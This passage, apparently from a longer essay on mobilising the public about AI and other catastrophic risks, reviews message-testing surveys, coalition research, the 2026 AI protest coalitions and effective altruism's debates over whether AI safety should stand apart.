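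Search data support the argument only weakly. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. But people often search for a name or a story they have just seen in the news. They may understand a warning about extinction and still have nothing to look up. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that searches do not reliably predict lasting mobilisation.

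Their best evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least persuasive of four messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

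Messages about jobs scored best on average, and those about children did well with little variation. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second worst in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, it came fourth of six, which fits Joseph Miller's experience of leafleting in London.

So a campaigner who wants the average American to sign a petition about AI should probably not open with extinction. But the test only compared messages with one another, so even the lowest-ranked message could persuade more people than saying nothing, and the top-ranked one might persuade hardly anyone to act. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely saw the threat to their own work as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme also had only three messages, so the wording of one could noticeably change the theme's average. Without one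 unpopular message about an AI therapist, the average for the mental health theme would have been zero instead of negative.

None of the six themes was a general warning about catastrophes, so the test doesn't settle whether one would work. It does suggest that it is easier to persuade people about specific dangers. The messages about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than those about existential risk, although both described deaths on a huge scale. People can picture a weapon and know who might use it. Trippenbach and colleagues thought that current fears about world security had probably raised the scores for weapons, so the advantage might not last.

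Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, whose surveys supply much of its evidence. The paper acknowledges that its strategy could fall short because a campaign about children might stop at age limits on chatbots, which Anton Leicht also fears. The strategy depends on turning anger about a particular harm into independent audits, safety tests before release and liability rules, which could also help against larger dangers. The paper cites environmentalism as a precedent for uniting separate complaints in this way, but calls the comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction.

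Events since then have weakened a strong version of their argument. Jacob Coxon's warning was about extinction, and PauseAI's sign-ups jumped that week. Nobody knows how many of the new volunteers were already afraid of AI. But some people do respond to talk of extinction, even if most would rather hear about their children or jobs.

### From answering a survey to joining

A movement doesn't need to persuade the average person. One American adult in a thousand would be about a quarter of a million people, far more than have attended any protest about AI. A survey's average score can miss a group that size, because a sample of 1,000 people would be expected to include only one of them. A message that most people dislike could therefore be the best one for finding committed activists, even though one that everyone mildly approves of might be better for winning a referendum.

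Seismic sorted its respondents into 20 groups by their opinions to try to identify promising minorities. One group, which it calls World Guardians, looks like a natural audience for a general movement. Its members worry about climate change more than most people do, and 57% of them are concerned about AI making decisions in war. They also vote and sign petitions more than average. Seismic estimates that they number 31.2 million in the five countries. But they are a statistical category, and most have presumably never thought of themselves as a group. Many probably already give their time to a climate group or a charity, so a general movement might be competing for that time.

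Concern is also a poor predictor of who takes part. More than half of the respondents in Evensen's British survey thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world than COVID-19, but only 3% said that they or a family member had joined the school strikes, and 3% said the same of Extinction Rebellion's protests. Weber suggested in 2006 that worry might be necessary for people to protect themselves but not sufficient.

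Surveys also miss how people usually make political decisions. Since the 1940s, election researchers have found that voters take many of their opinions from people they know and trust. A survey respondent reading a message alone has no union representative to recommend it and no friend to go to a meeting with. The respondent also does not have to choose between a candidate who promises to prepare for pandemics and one who promises lower taxes.

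Organisers could learn more by sending a leaflet about one danger to some households and a leaflet about several to others, chosen at random. They could then count how many people from each group came to a meeting and how many were still coming six months later.

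## What happens when separate movements work in coalition?

Campaigners can help one another without adopting a common name. A peace group can borrow tactics from feminists, and a trade union can join environmentalists for a single march. For people who want to reduce several catastrophic risks, such cooperation is the main alternative to a general community, because nobody has to change what they care about most.

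### What the women's movement gave the peace movement

Meyer and Whittier (1994), in *Social Movement Spillover*, argued that movements grow out of one another and influence one another even without a formal alliance. They studied how the women's movement affected the American peace movement of the 1980s, which included the Freeze campaign. It did so in four ways: organisations formed coalitions, activists from both movements mixed in the same local circles, some people moved from one movement to the other, and the women's movement had changed the politics and culture in which peace activists worked.

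In November 1980, around 2,000 women surrounded the Pentagon and wove yarn across its doors. In 1983 others set up a women's peace camp beside an army depot in upstate New York. Several of the best-known peace leaders were women, including Forsberg and Helen Caldicott, a doctor who toured the country describing what a nuclear bomb would do to a city. Timing probably also helped draw feminists into the peace movement. Many American feminists had spent a decade working for the Equal Rights Amendment, and the deadline for ratifying it passed in June 1982, less than three weeks after the great Freeze rally in New York. Activists who had just lost on one issue had a good reason to work on another that was drawing huge crowds.

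It is hard to separate sources of influence in a case study like this. Peace groups in the 1980s often made decisions by consensus, as feminist groups did, but Quakers had worked that way for centuries and had already taught the method to opponents of nuclear power. The general point is still convincing, and it means a small movement can gain from a large one without merging with it, provided the two have members or friends in common.

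### Organisations with two identities

Some organisations belong to two movements at once. In *Hybrid activism*, Heaney and Rojas (2014) studied such organisations in the American antiwar movement after the attacks of 11 September 2001. US Labor Against the War, for instance, belonged to both the peace movement and the trade union movement.

Heaney and Rojas found that hybrid antiwar groups had more central positions in the network of contacts between organisations and brought more people to demonstrations. People who had been active in other movements were also more likely than newcomers to join a hybrid group. Research on companies had given some reason to expect hybrids to do badly. It found that a company which straddles two industries may trade at a discount, because stock analysts usually specialise in one industry and don't know how to judge it. Heaney and Rojas found no such penalty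 among antiwar groups.

In *Organizing Women as Women*, Goss and Heaney (2010) explain the success of two other groups in a similar way. Code Pink opposed the Iraq war and the Million Mom March supported gun control, and both recruited women as women when other women's groups were struggling to keep their members.

None of this proves that a double identity increases turnout. The organisers who start hybrid groups probably already know people in both movements, and they might have drawn as many people under any name. The antiwar hybrids also combined a single demand, ending the wars, with an identity their members already had. A farmers' group campaigning for food reserves could copy this model, but it would be harder for a group whose second identity was "people concerned about global catastrophe", because few people would recognise themselves in it.

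Individuals can also link movements. *Protest as a relational field* (Hoffmann, Santos and Mercea, 2025) points out that research has concentrated on organisations, but that people who attend different movements' protests may also bring new allies together.

### Why coalitions form and break up

In late 1999 trade unionists, environmentalists and many others went to Seattle to protest against a meeting of the World Trade Organization (WTO). *Coalitions of Contention* (Levi and Murphy, 2006) compares the alliances that formed there with attempts that failed. Partners needed common interests and a common way of describing the problem. Each organisation's representatives also had to expect a benefit from pooling resources, and they had to make believable promises to deliver what they had offered and to settle the inevitable disputes. A union, for example, will hesitate to bring thousands of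 members to a march if it can't trust the other groups to stay on the agreed route.

Levi and Murphy call this kind of alliance an event coalition because it forms around one protest. Much of the work was local, even though the protest was about world trade. *Thinking Locally, Acting Globally* (Murphy and Pfaff, 2005) found that international movement organisations contributed only modestly compared with national interest groups, which put their resources into local organising.

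Their explanation of how event coalitions form doesn't tell us which ones will last. After Seattle, some unions stayed closer to the environmentalists than others. The Teamsters, who had marched there, supported drilling for oil in an Arctic wildlife refuge in 2001 because it promised jobs. The Steelworkers kept working with environmentalists and founded the BlueGreen Alliance with the Sierra Club in 2006. In the late 1990s, a company called Maxxam had controlled both Kaiser Aluminum, which had locked out about 3,000 steelworkers, and Pacific Lumber, which was cutting down old redwoods in California. The locked-out workers and the forest campaigners had the same opponent, and they had got to know each other before Seattle.

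*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) lists five factors that help coalitions to form: social ties like these, suitable organisational structures, shared ideology or identity, the institutional environment, and resources. In its review of the research, the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) concludes that loosely affiliated groups may not need to share an ideology, while those whose members meet often may depend on it more.

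The two largest coalitions against the Iraq war disagreed about how many issues to campaign on. ANSWER liked to denounce American imperialism as a whole. United for Peace and Justice thought it could build the broadest coalition by focusing on ending the war, the one issue on which most organisations agreed, according to Inside Higher Ed. They marched together in Washington in September 2005 and then split. Heaney and Rojas (2008), in *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement*, found that changing which coalition led a protest did not significantly change the crowd's demographics, but did attract people with different political attitudes and levels of commitment. The split weakened ties between former partners, but organisations that had stayed out of the quarrel could still act as go-betweens, which limited the damage.

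A shared opponent brings people together quickly, but some of them will leave once that opponent is out of office. After Barack Obama's election in 2008, many Democrats stopped going to antiwar demonstrations, although American troops stayed in Iraq for three more years and Obama sent more to Afghanistan. Evidently many of them had been protesting against George W. Bush as much as against the war.

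### A green peace

Greenpeace's founders in Vancouver came from both the peace and environmental movements, and included Quakers who opposed war and members of the Sierra Club. In 1969 the United States set off an underground nuclear explosion on Amchitka, an Alaskan island inside a wildlife refuge, and it planned a larger one. The group first called itself the Don't Make a Wave Committee, because people feared that a blast in an earthquake zone would cause a tidal wave. Members could oppose the larger test because they objected to the bomb or because of its effect on sea otters. The name Greenpeace came from a meeting that someone ended by saying "peace", when a young member called Bill Darnell suggested making it a green peace.

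The United States carried out the test in November 1971 but gave up the island as a test site the next year. In 1975 Greenpeace began campaigning against whaling, and it gradually became known mainly as an environmental organisation, though it kept campaigning against nuclear weapons. Environmentalism and opposition to nuclear weapons fitted together because nuclear tests damaged the natural world as well as preparing for war. The founders saw this without needing a theory of catastrophe, and Greenpeace did not later expand its campaigns to pandemics or asteroids.

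### The Elders' letter

On 15 February 2024, The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, published an open letter with the Future of Life Institute to unite people against four threats to all humanity: climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity* (Duncan, 2024) reports that more than 130 politicians, celebrities, entrepreneurs and investors signed it. Signatories from all four fields included Christiana Figueres, who led the United Nations climate negotiations; Mohamed ElBaradei, former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency; Joy Phumaphi of a pandemic monitoring board; and the AI researchers Hinton and Bengio (The Elders, 2024).

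The signatories made the same diagnosis for all four dangers, that leaders prefer short-term fixes and lack the will to act, but they proposed separate remedies. They asked governments to agree on how to finance clean energy, restart arms control talks, conclude a fair pandemic treaty and start building global rules for AI. Specialists in each field were already asking for these things. The list included no cross-cutting measure, such as food reserves, and no institution to deal with all four dangers.

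The Elders and the Future of Life Institute promised to rally a global coalition in the following months. They produced a series of short films, and The Elders sent partners a campaign pack to use before the UN Summit of the Future that September. An effect on policy is hard to find. The summit's Pact for the Future did mention existential risks. Countries adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but they had been negotiating it since before the letter. The nuclear situation got worse, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

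The public response was small. The Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* has 2,672 signatures. The institute's 2023 letter on pausing AI has 31,810, and its 2025 statement against superintelligence has 134,015, about fifty times as many as the open letter. This comparison is better than most because the institute helped to organise all three. But the 2023 letter came out just after ChatGPT had put AI in the news, and The Elders were trying to reach heads of government, who may care more about Ban Ki-moon's signature than about those of 100,000 members of the public. One letter can't settle how popular a general cause might be, but this one drew few public signatures despite famous backers, four well-known dangers and translations into six languages.

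### Many worries about one technology

Organisers of the 2026 AI coalitions instead started with one technology and looked for people who feared it for different reasons.

Pull the Plug, which organised the London march of February 2026 with PauseAI, is a good example of spillover from the climate movement. Harry Atkinson founded it in late 2025 with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. Extinction Rebellion had long called for a citizens' assembly on the climate, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear evidence and recommend policies. Pull the Plug wants assemblies with legally binding powers to decide how companies develop AI. Lurken told Transformer that campaigners against present harms and those who fear extinction both have good points and need to work together to have an impact.

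About 300 people were at the march at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. One marcher, who came with two other picture-book authors and illustrators, had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. Many people brought up data centres and their water use. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, spoke about the power of large companies and hardly mentioned AI. The marchers whom Transformer's reporter asked had not been following the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had dominated the week's technology news, so the organisers had clearly reached beyond the people who usually follow AI policy.

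Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd that they disagreed about many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down. That agreement was enough for a march, but it would be less useful in a negotiation, because a law that paid illustrators for the use of their work would satisfy the woman with the flag without reducing the danger of extinction. The marchers did not have to resolve this on the day. They ended with their own assembly, where they discussed their fears in small groups.

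Peace groups may also have a reason to join such alliances. Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, and a PauseAI organiser spoke about them at the march.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute helped bring together a much larger and stranger alliance in the United States. More than 40 organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, an AFP report, names individual supporters ranging from Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, to the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who ran for president from the left.

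The declaration has 34 principles under five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrations of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and holding companies accountable. Some principles are specific, such as denying AI systems legal personhood, requiring labels on AI-generated content, and making executives criminally liable if their products cause serious harm. The Future of Life Institute also launched an $8 million advertising campaign in five states, including Iowa and Michigan, under the slogan "Protect What's Human".

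Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, described the danger to AFP as a "race to replace" people and their jobs. This is close to Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to begin with jobs and children. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which is one of the endorsing organisations. A voter in Iowa can dislike the idea of a company replacing every worker without believing that AI could kill everyone.

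The list's 34 principles include something for every signatory, but it could never go on a ballot paper as Forsberg's freeze did. Signing also requires little of them. Levi and Murphy's harder conditions, pooled resources and believable promises, apply only when a teachers' union and a conservative broadcaster have to spend money together or lobby for the same bill.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is meant to be more permanent. It has a chief executive, more than 50 member organisations on four continents, and a steering committee that includes the Future of Life Institute and Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded in Montreal. Its work includes coordinating policy across American states, Congress and other countries, testing campaign messages, and designing AI systems that its members would consider safe and fair. Members such as the Atlantic Council and Aspen Digital are used to talking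 to officials, so the coalition looks more like a policy network than the start of a mass movement.

### Data centres

AI campaigners find some unlikely allies among people who oppose data centres at planning meetings. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and many use a lot of water for cooling, so people who live nearby may object even if they have no opinion about superintelligence. Global Action Plan, a British environmental group, supported the London march and coordinated several demonstrations against data centres around the country the same weekend. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* includes housing campaigners among the British groups that now oppose the industry's plans. They have their own reason to object, because in 2022 London officials warned that new homes in the west of the city might have to wait years for an electricity connection,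 partly because data centres had taken up the spare capacity.

In the United States these campaigns have had some success. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a huge data centre called Project Blue, after hundreds of residents came to meetings to complain about the water and power it would use in a desert. That December more than 230 environmental and other groups asked Congress to halt construction of new data centres nationwide, and Senator Sanders also called for a halt.

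Someone who thinks AI is dangerous can support all of this, because companies need data centres to train more powerful models. But the alliance is fragile. After the vote in Tucson, Project Blue's developers said they would cool the buildings with air instead of water, and kept trying to build outside the city. Air cooling partly addresses neighbours' worries about the wells, but not anyone's worries about what the computers will be used to train. And if a company gives up on one town and builds in another, the risk of catastrophe stays the same even though the first town has won.

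### Distrust among possible allies

Some groups that could join these coalitions distrust the people who warn most loudly about AI. Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group, has campaigned for years against the use of AI in surveillance and war. When the heads of AI companies began to call for slower development in September 2026, the group's director, Evan Greer, responded with *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). She agreed that the technology was dangerous and wanted strict regulation to address harms already done as well as future ones. But she thought lawmakers should listen to independent experts and the people most affected, not to executives who thought they were the best people to write the rules.

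Greer also wanted rules that would not undermine open-source models or strengthen the largest companies. This is an obstacle to agreement with many AI safety groups. No government can recall a model once a company has published it for anyone to copy and modify, so people who fear catastrophe often want controls before release. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter on AI licensing, presenting it as a way to address both present harms and future threats. But large companies can easily pay for the lawyers and tests that a licence requires, while small developers may not be able to. A rule written to prevent extinction could therefore strengthen the companies Greer distrusts most.

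The two sides could leave open models out of their joint demands and work together on liability for harm, which both support. The safety groups could also help by keeping some distance from the companies. Greer directed her criticism at executives, but much of the money for AI safety comes from people who made fortunes in the industry. Suspicion of the executives can easily spread to the groups they once funded.

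### Have any of these coalitions changed policy?

The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the coalition with a similar name are too new to have much of a legislative record, so a vote from before either existed is better evidence. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, originally for ten years. Attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors, child safety groups, musicians, AI safety organisations and Bannon had all objected to it. They wanted very different state laws, but they only had to agree that states should remain free to pass them.

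It is unclear how much the campaigners contributed, since senators also listen to governors from their own party. The victory was also not final, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Still, the vote shows how people with almost nothing else in common can block a proposal they all dislike. They would have found it much harder to agree on a new law.

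Unlikely allies have won on other subjects too. *Power to the Partners*, an extract in Stanford Social Innovation Review from a study of more than 1,700 American coalitions, describes how business groups, religious organisations and Black Lives activists persuaded Mississippi legislators in 2020 to take the Confederate battle emblem off the state flag. The legislators could grant the whole request in one vote. One success doesn't show how often such coalitions fail, but it suggests that they should choose requests like this one.

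Some AI groups have turned to elections. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that Guardrails Action warned politicians in October that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations. Politicians have reason to take the warning seriously only if the groups can influence votes, which a long list of signatories doesn't prove.

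So far, campaigners have found it easier to unite people against a company, a weapons test or a bill than against catastrophic risks in general. This comparison is somewhat skewed, because sociologists mostly study protests, which nearly always have an opponent, and The Elders' letter is only one attempt at a broader appeal. The first Earth Day also brought 20 million people together without a common demand, though most of them could see or smell the pollution they were protesting.

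People who want to reduce several catastrophic risks could use the same method without asking anyone to adopt a new cause. A bill to fund emergency food production, for instance, might win support from farmers who want a guaranteed buyer, charities that feed the poor, and doctors who campaign against nuclear weapons. The organisers would need to know that the measure would help after a volcanic eruption as well as a war, but the farmers wouldn't have to care about either risk.

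## Does a broad community help or hold back the causes inside it?

Effective altruism is the closest thing to a general community that includes AI safety. For over ten years, people trying to prevent human extinction have shared conferences, student groups and donors with people who pay for malaria nets or campaign against factory farming. Groups in a coalition, by contrast, share only a march or a bill. Since at least 2022, effective altruists have argued about whether the causes would be better off apart.

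Effective altruism came to combine work on global poverty and extinction risk without anyone planning it. In 2011 the people behind two young organisations, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, needed a name for an umbrella charity and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Most early supporters came from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and wanted to help the world's poorest people. Over the next decade many of them decided that preventing extinction would do even more good, and they stayed in the movement.

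### The proposal for a separate movement

By 2022 some members thought the combination was putting people off. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) complained that effective altruists kept introducing the danger from AI by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. He thought telling anyone under about 50 that AI might kill them and everyone they know would work better.

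Alexander also doubted that longtermism often changes what people should do, and had to invent a case in which it would. In it, a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. A donor who counts only the living would be indifferent, while a longtermist would choose the chance to prevent the war, for the sake of everyone who could be born later.

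Donors hardly ever face that choice. Alexander estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which a donor could save through good global health charities for about $30 million. He thought the same money could probably reduce existential risk by much more than one in a million, so spending it that way would make sense even to someone who gave future people no weight. The journalist Matt Yglesias, writing from outside the movement, similarly argued in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that reducing existential risk seems important without any grand philosophy.

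That August a co-founder of the effective altruism group at Microsoft took up the complaint and proposed a separate movement against extinction. Every year the group invited colleagues to give to charities with strong evidence behind them. The co-founder feared that interested colleagues would look up effective altruism, find that its leading members now cared more about AI, and feel duped. People who wanted to help the poor could keep the name "effective altruism" for themselves. The new movement could recruit people who just didn't want to die, and offer them high salaries and a heroic job without worrying about whether that was altruistic.

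A reader objected that fear for one's own life is a poor reason to take such a job. Suppose the risk from AI this century is 10%, everyone in AI safety together can cut it by a tenth, and one person does a ten-thousandth of their work. That person's career lowers the risk by

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.0001 = 0.000001$$

Alexander valued this same one in a million at 7,000 lives, so an altruist has a good reason to take the job. But by the reader's figures, the job improves the worker's own chance of survival by less than twenty minutes of moderate exercise would.

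The organiser answered that a movement also needs voters and officials, who have to give up far less. Most people would let their government test sewage for new viruses because they are afraid of catching one. That is a fair answer about public support, but it also implies that a movement founded on self-preservation could have millions of sympathisers and still depend on altruists for most of its staff.

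### Zabel's case for recruiting through existential risk

Claire Zabel was better placed than most to act on these ideas because she led the Open Philanthropy team that funded efforts to recruit people into longtermist work. She wrote a memo on the subject in July 2022 and published it in June 2023 as her own opinion.

Zabel asked her colleagues to imagine waking up with no memory of how they had come to their views, and then learning that AI or an engineered virus might soon kill everyone. She thought they would seek help by telling people that a small group was doing something reckless with technology, that it might kill them and their families, and that it would be good and noble to stop it. She doubted that they would first teach people a demanding moral philosophy. She suspected that effective altruists preferred to start with the philosophy because they had done so themselves and because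 it attracted people they liked.

She thought the direct message had become easier to believe. Anybody could see that AI was improving quickly, and COVID-19 had made people take pandemics more seriously and trust the authorities less.

Zabel also gave the best evidence against her own proposal. She knew of relatively few people working full time on AI or biological risks who had started only because of the idea of existential risk, although she thought this was less true by 2023. A surprisingly large share had come through effective altruism. This may be partly because effective altruists had spent years building student groups and conferences under their own name, while groups named after existential risk, like the one at Stanford, were rare. A fair comparison would need similar spending on both kinds of outreach.

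She therefore asked for modest changes, with more experiments and a medium-sized shift of effort for a few years. Courses, videos and retreats about existential risk could exist alongside the old ones. She was unsure about building new institutions such as an "Existential Risk Forum". People use a discussion site because other people are there, so a second site might stay empty or take enough readers from the first to weaken both.

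Some of Zabel's readers wanted to drop general labels and recruit people straight into AI safety or biosecurity. She supported doing some of that, but still thought a broader label was useful for teaching ideas that apply to several dangers, such as the difference between a global catastrophe and an existential one.

### Goals and means

William MacAskill had already answered the general argument in a long comment under Alexander's post. He was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, a book promoting longtermism, so he had a stake in the term. He mainly advised promoting goals rather than means, because a means can stop serving its goal when circumstances or knowledge change.

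One of his examples was a campaign that tells people to eat less meat for their health. Some of them will switch from beef to chicken. A chicken provides far less meat than a cow, so if the campaigners' real concern was animal suffering, they may have made it worse. His other example was 1970s environmentalists, whose campaign against nuclear power left later environmentalists hostile to a clean source of energy.

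MacAskill thought recruiting people through existential risk could go wrong in similar ways. If AI progress slowed, longtermists would look for the next best way to help future generations, but people who had joined out of fear might leave. Others might decide that the enormous benefits safe AI would bring them, perhaps even immortality, were worth the gamble, and push companies to go faster. The recruits would also have little reason to worry about a future in which humanity survives but AI locks in bad values. MacAskill thought a large part of the future's value could be lost that way.

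MacAskill's meat example is convincing, but his nuclear example fits less well. The protesters were not trying to protect the climate, and for many of them stopping reactors was nearly the goal itself. Most people also want to stay alive for its own sake. His advice therefore applies mainly to recruiters who privately want something else.

How much this matters depends on how soon priorities will change. If the dangerous period for AI is the next ten years, as many in AI safety believe, a movement can manage without people who would also be good at choosing the priorities of 2050. But effective altruists changed their own priorities a great deal between 2011 and 2022. One of Zabel's readers pointed out that if they had stopped teaching their principles in the early 2010s and promoted only their conclusions, they might have taken much longer to notice AI.

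MacAskill ended by suggesting that people promote both ideas and see which catches on. He cited the message tests in which "existential risk" did worse than other general names, but those tests can't show who would later change careers.

### Which reason should recruiters give?

By late 2023 several organisations had dropped "longtermism" from the names of programmes and funds. Giving What We Can also named its new fund for reducing global catastrophic risks "Risk and Resilience". Barnes (2023) explained in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* why he mildly opposed the change.

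He thought the new reason would lead people to different work. Longtermists tend to follow Parfit in caring far more about extinction than about a disaster from which a few survivors could recover. They also care whether a civilisation that avoids disaster achieves 1% or 99% of its potential. People whose stated aim is to prevent catastrophes can easily ignore both differences and may neglect slow work such as reforming institutions.

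Barnes also worried about honesty, and thought an organisation should tell people if its own reason for wanting them to do something differs from the one it uses to persuade them. Effective altruists had promoted longtermism loudly in 2022 and then almost disowned the word, with little explanation. He added that people who had never learned to compare causes would be unlikely to switch if the case for working on catastrophes turned out to be wrong.

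An AI safety researcher replied that Barnes was wrong to treat the new label as public relations. She was not a longtermist, and expected that many others who could contribute weren't either. For them, "global catastrophic risk" accurately described what they wanted to prevent. A researcher at Giving What We Can similarly explained that the organisation had chosen a name that covered both donors who want to protect future generations and those who want to protect people alive today. Zabel pointed out that she had written her memo in the summer of 2022, before FTX collapsed and effective altruists had their worst publicity.

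These replies answer most of the objection about honesty, since a fund that tells donors about both motives isn't deceiving them. The objection still applies to a longtermist recruiter who mentions only the danger to the listener's family. Another participant thought this kind of appeal was more misleading than anything Barnes had criticised. For one person's own safety, a 2% chance of a virus that kills half of humanity is as bad as a 1% chance of extinction. Someone who joins because they are afraid of dying should therefore care about many disasters that a recruiter worried only about extinction would leave out. Their motive fits a community concerned with all global catastrophes better than one that secretly ranks them by the chance of killing everyone.

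Zabel was uncomfortable about introducing people to effective altruism as an open question when the recruiters were fairly confident of the answer they wanted people to reach. She thought it would be more honest to tell people about the danger at once.

Nobody in the exchange knew whether the new names worked. David Moss of Rethink Priorities said he had seen no study that directly compared them, and that his own organisation's tests were not intended to do so. Open Philanthropy has given Rethink Priorities $88,240 for experiments on how the public responds to different branding for effective altruism and longtermism.

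### Should AI safety stand apart?

By 2023 MacAskill no longer wanted AI safety to remain so closely tied to effective altruism, though he wanted the word "longtermism" to survive. He argued that AI safety had become big enough to have its own movement. Global health, farm animal welfare and, to some extent, pandemic preparedness had organisations and supporters long before effective altruism existed, whereas AI safety had mostly grown up within it. He feared that AI safety would end up "eating" effective altruism, which would be a great loss if AI progress slowed or if the case for worrying about AI turned out to be wrong in important ways.

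In September 2023, Barnes suggested in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* that AI safety should grow among machine learning researchers while effective altruism grew in other causes. Effective altruists would then be one group of contributors to AI safety among many, as they already were in global health. By one reader's rough figures, they spent about 400 million dollars on global health in 2021, or about 0.6% of the nearly 70 billion dollars in development assistance for health that year. Somebody who cares about malaria can leave effective altruism and still find plenty of colleagues and employers.

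AI safety also seemed to be losing people because it lacked a clear identity of its own. At a large effective altruism conference in London, one reader met someone who hadn't known that people there would talk about AI safety, and who had come only because someone suggested it after an AI safety fellowship.

Some members disliked the idea of separating. One had chosen AI safety by applying the movement's principles, and thought that having spotted the danger early was among the best evidence for those principles. Another feared that separate conferences would leave each side talking only to people who agreed with it. A third suggested that AI safety didn't have to be a movement. Most people who work in global health belong to a profession and are under less pressure to think alike.

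For simplicity, Barnes's diagrams of how the causes overlapped left out longtermist work on anything except AI. A reader immediately asked about the missing risks, such as volcanoes, nuclear war and pandemics. AI safety can manage alone because it has donors and hundreds of workers. Nuclear specialists have their own institutions, even if they are short of money. But a researcher who studies how to feed people after a volcanic eruption has no large movement to go back to, and would lose the most if every cause that could manage alone left the broad community.

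### What the causes cost one another

Members of a broad community often need different things from it. In Zabel's example, someone who studies wild animal suffering wants to talk freely about whether insects have feelings, while a colleague who works on policy in Washington wants the movement to look respectable. Both may be right about what their own work requires, but they appear on the same websites and at the same conferences.

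Belonging to a group with several causes also makes it socially awkward to argue forcefully that one is far more important than the others, according to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. For example, someone who believes that AI may kill everyone within ten years may hesitate to say that AI matters far more than malaria to people who have spent their lives working on malaria.

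Other members complain of the opposite problem. In 2023 a student organiser described pressure within university groups to agree that AI was the top priority. MacAskill replied that he had felt similar pressure to hold particular beliefs, and worried that he would have had different ones in another social circle. He attributed the pressure partly to how people measure success, since it is much easier to count new AI safety researchers than members who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

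A former manager of CEA's grants to local groups says that between 2018 and 2021, CEA judged groups largely by examples of members who had gone on to jobs it considered promising. An organiser giving a member career advice therefore knew that the group's funding might depend on what the member decided. The manager now thinks this was a mistake, and compares it to a university careers adviser's job depending on how many students enter certain professions.

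Shlegeris and the student probably both described the same community accurately, since speakers can avoid ranking the causes in public while funders and friends make the ranking clear in private. A community for catastrophic risks in general would face a milder version of this tension, because all its members would want to prevent disasters. It would still have to tell volcano researchers that most members consider AI more dangerous.

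The causes in a broad community also share reputational damage. People in the movement had held up Sam Bankman-Fried as an example of someone who got rich in order to give. When his exchange FTX collapsed, a volunteer raising money for malaria nets had to answer for fraud at a company they had nothing to do with. CEA has treated the aftermath partly as a communication problem. The former grants manager objects that better publicity would not restore trust, because the movement's leaders had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried and people had reason to trust them less.

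A separate name would have given AI safety only limited protection from the FTX scandal, because organisations that share a donor can share a scandal. FTX paid the Center for AI Safety 6.5 million dollars in 2022, and the managers of the bankrupt company later went to court for information about the money.

AI safety had earlier benefited from sharing a reputation with effective altruism. Zabel acknowledged that effective altruism's work for the poor had made existential risk seem less strange and linked it to a record of real achievements. By 2023 she thought most or all of this advantage was gone. Meanwhile, some members who worked on poverty or animals believed that the longtermists were damaging *their* reputation.

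### How one cause takes over

AI safety gained more from recruitment than global health did, which helps explain why it came to dominate the community. A donor who wants to fight malaria can pay an experienced charity to hand out more nets, and neither needs a community to do this. For many years, AI safety donors had few comparable options. Progress depended on finding people who cared enough to work out for themselves what needed doing, so student groups and conferences were unusually valuable, and AI safety donors were willing to pay for them. In 2023, 80% of the Centre for Effective Altruism's budget came from Open Philanthropy's team for catastrophic risks.

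Newcomers met mostly people who worked on AI and concluded that AI was the movement's purpose. A global health worker asked the organisers of a conference in Boston whether it would be worth attending. They expected about 10% of attendees to focus on global health and development, and planned to give the subject about 15% of the programme. This was enough for the worker, who said that half as many attendees from the field would have made the trip doubtful. Once people start to stay away because too few attendees share their interests, the conference becomes less useful to those who do share them.

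This can happen even if nobody intends it and even if AI doesn't deserve the priority it gets. One participant in the 2023 discussion warned that the community could fill up with people worried about extinction because recruitment suited that cause best, and that members might then mistake their numbers for evidence that they were right. The same could happen in a general community for catastrophic risks, because AI safety would bring most of the money and people.

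### What followed

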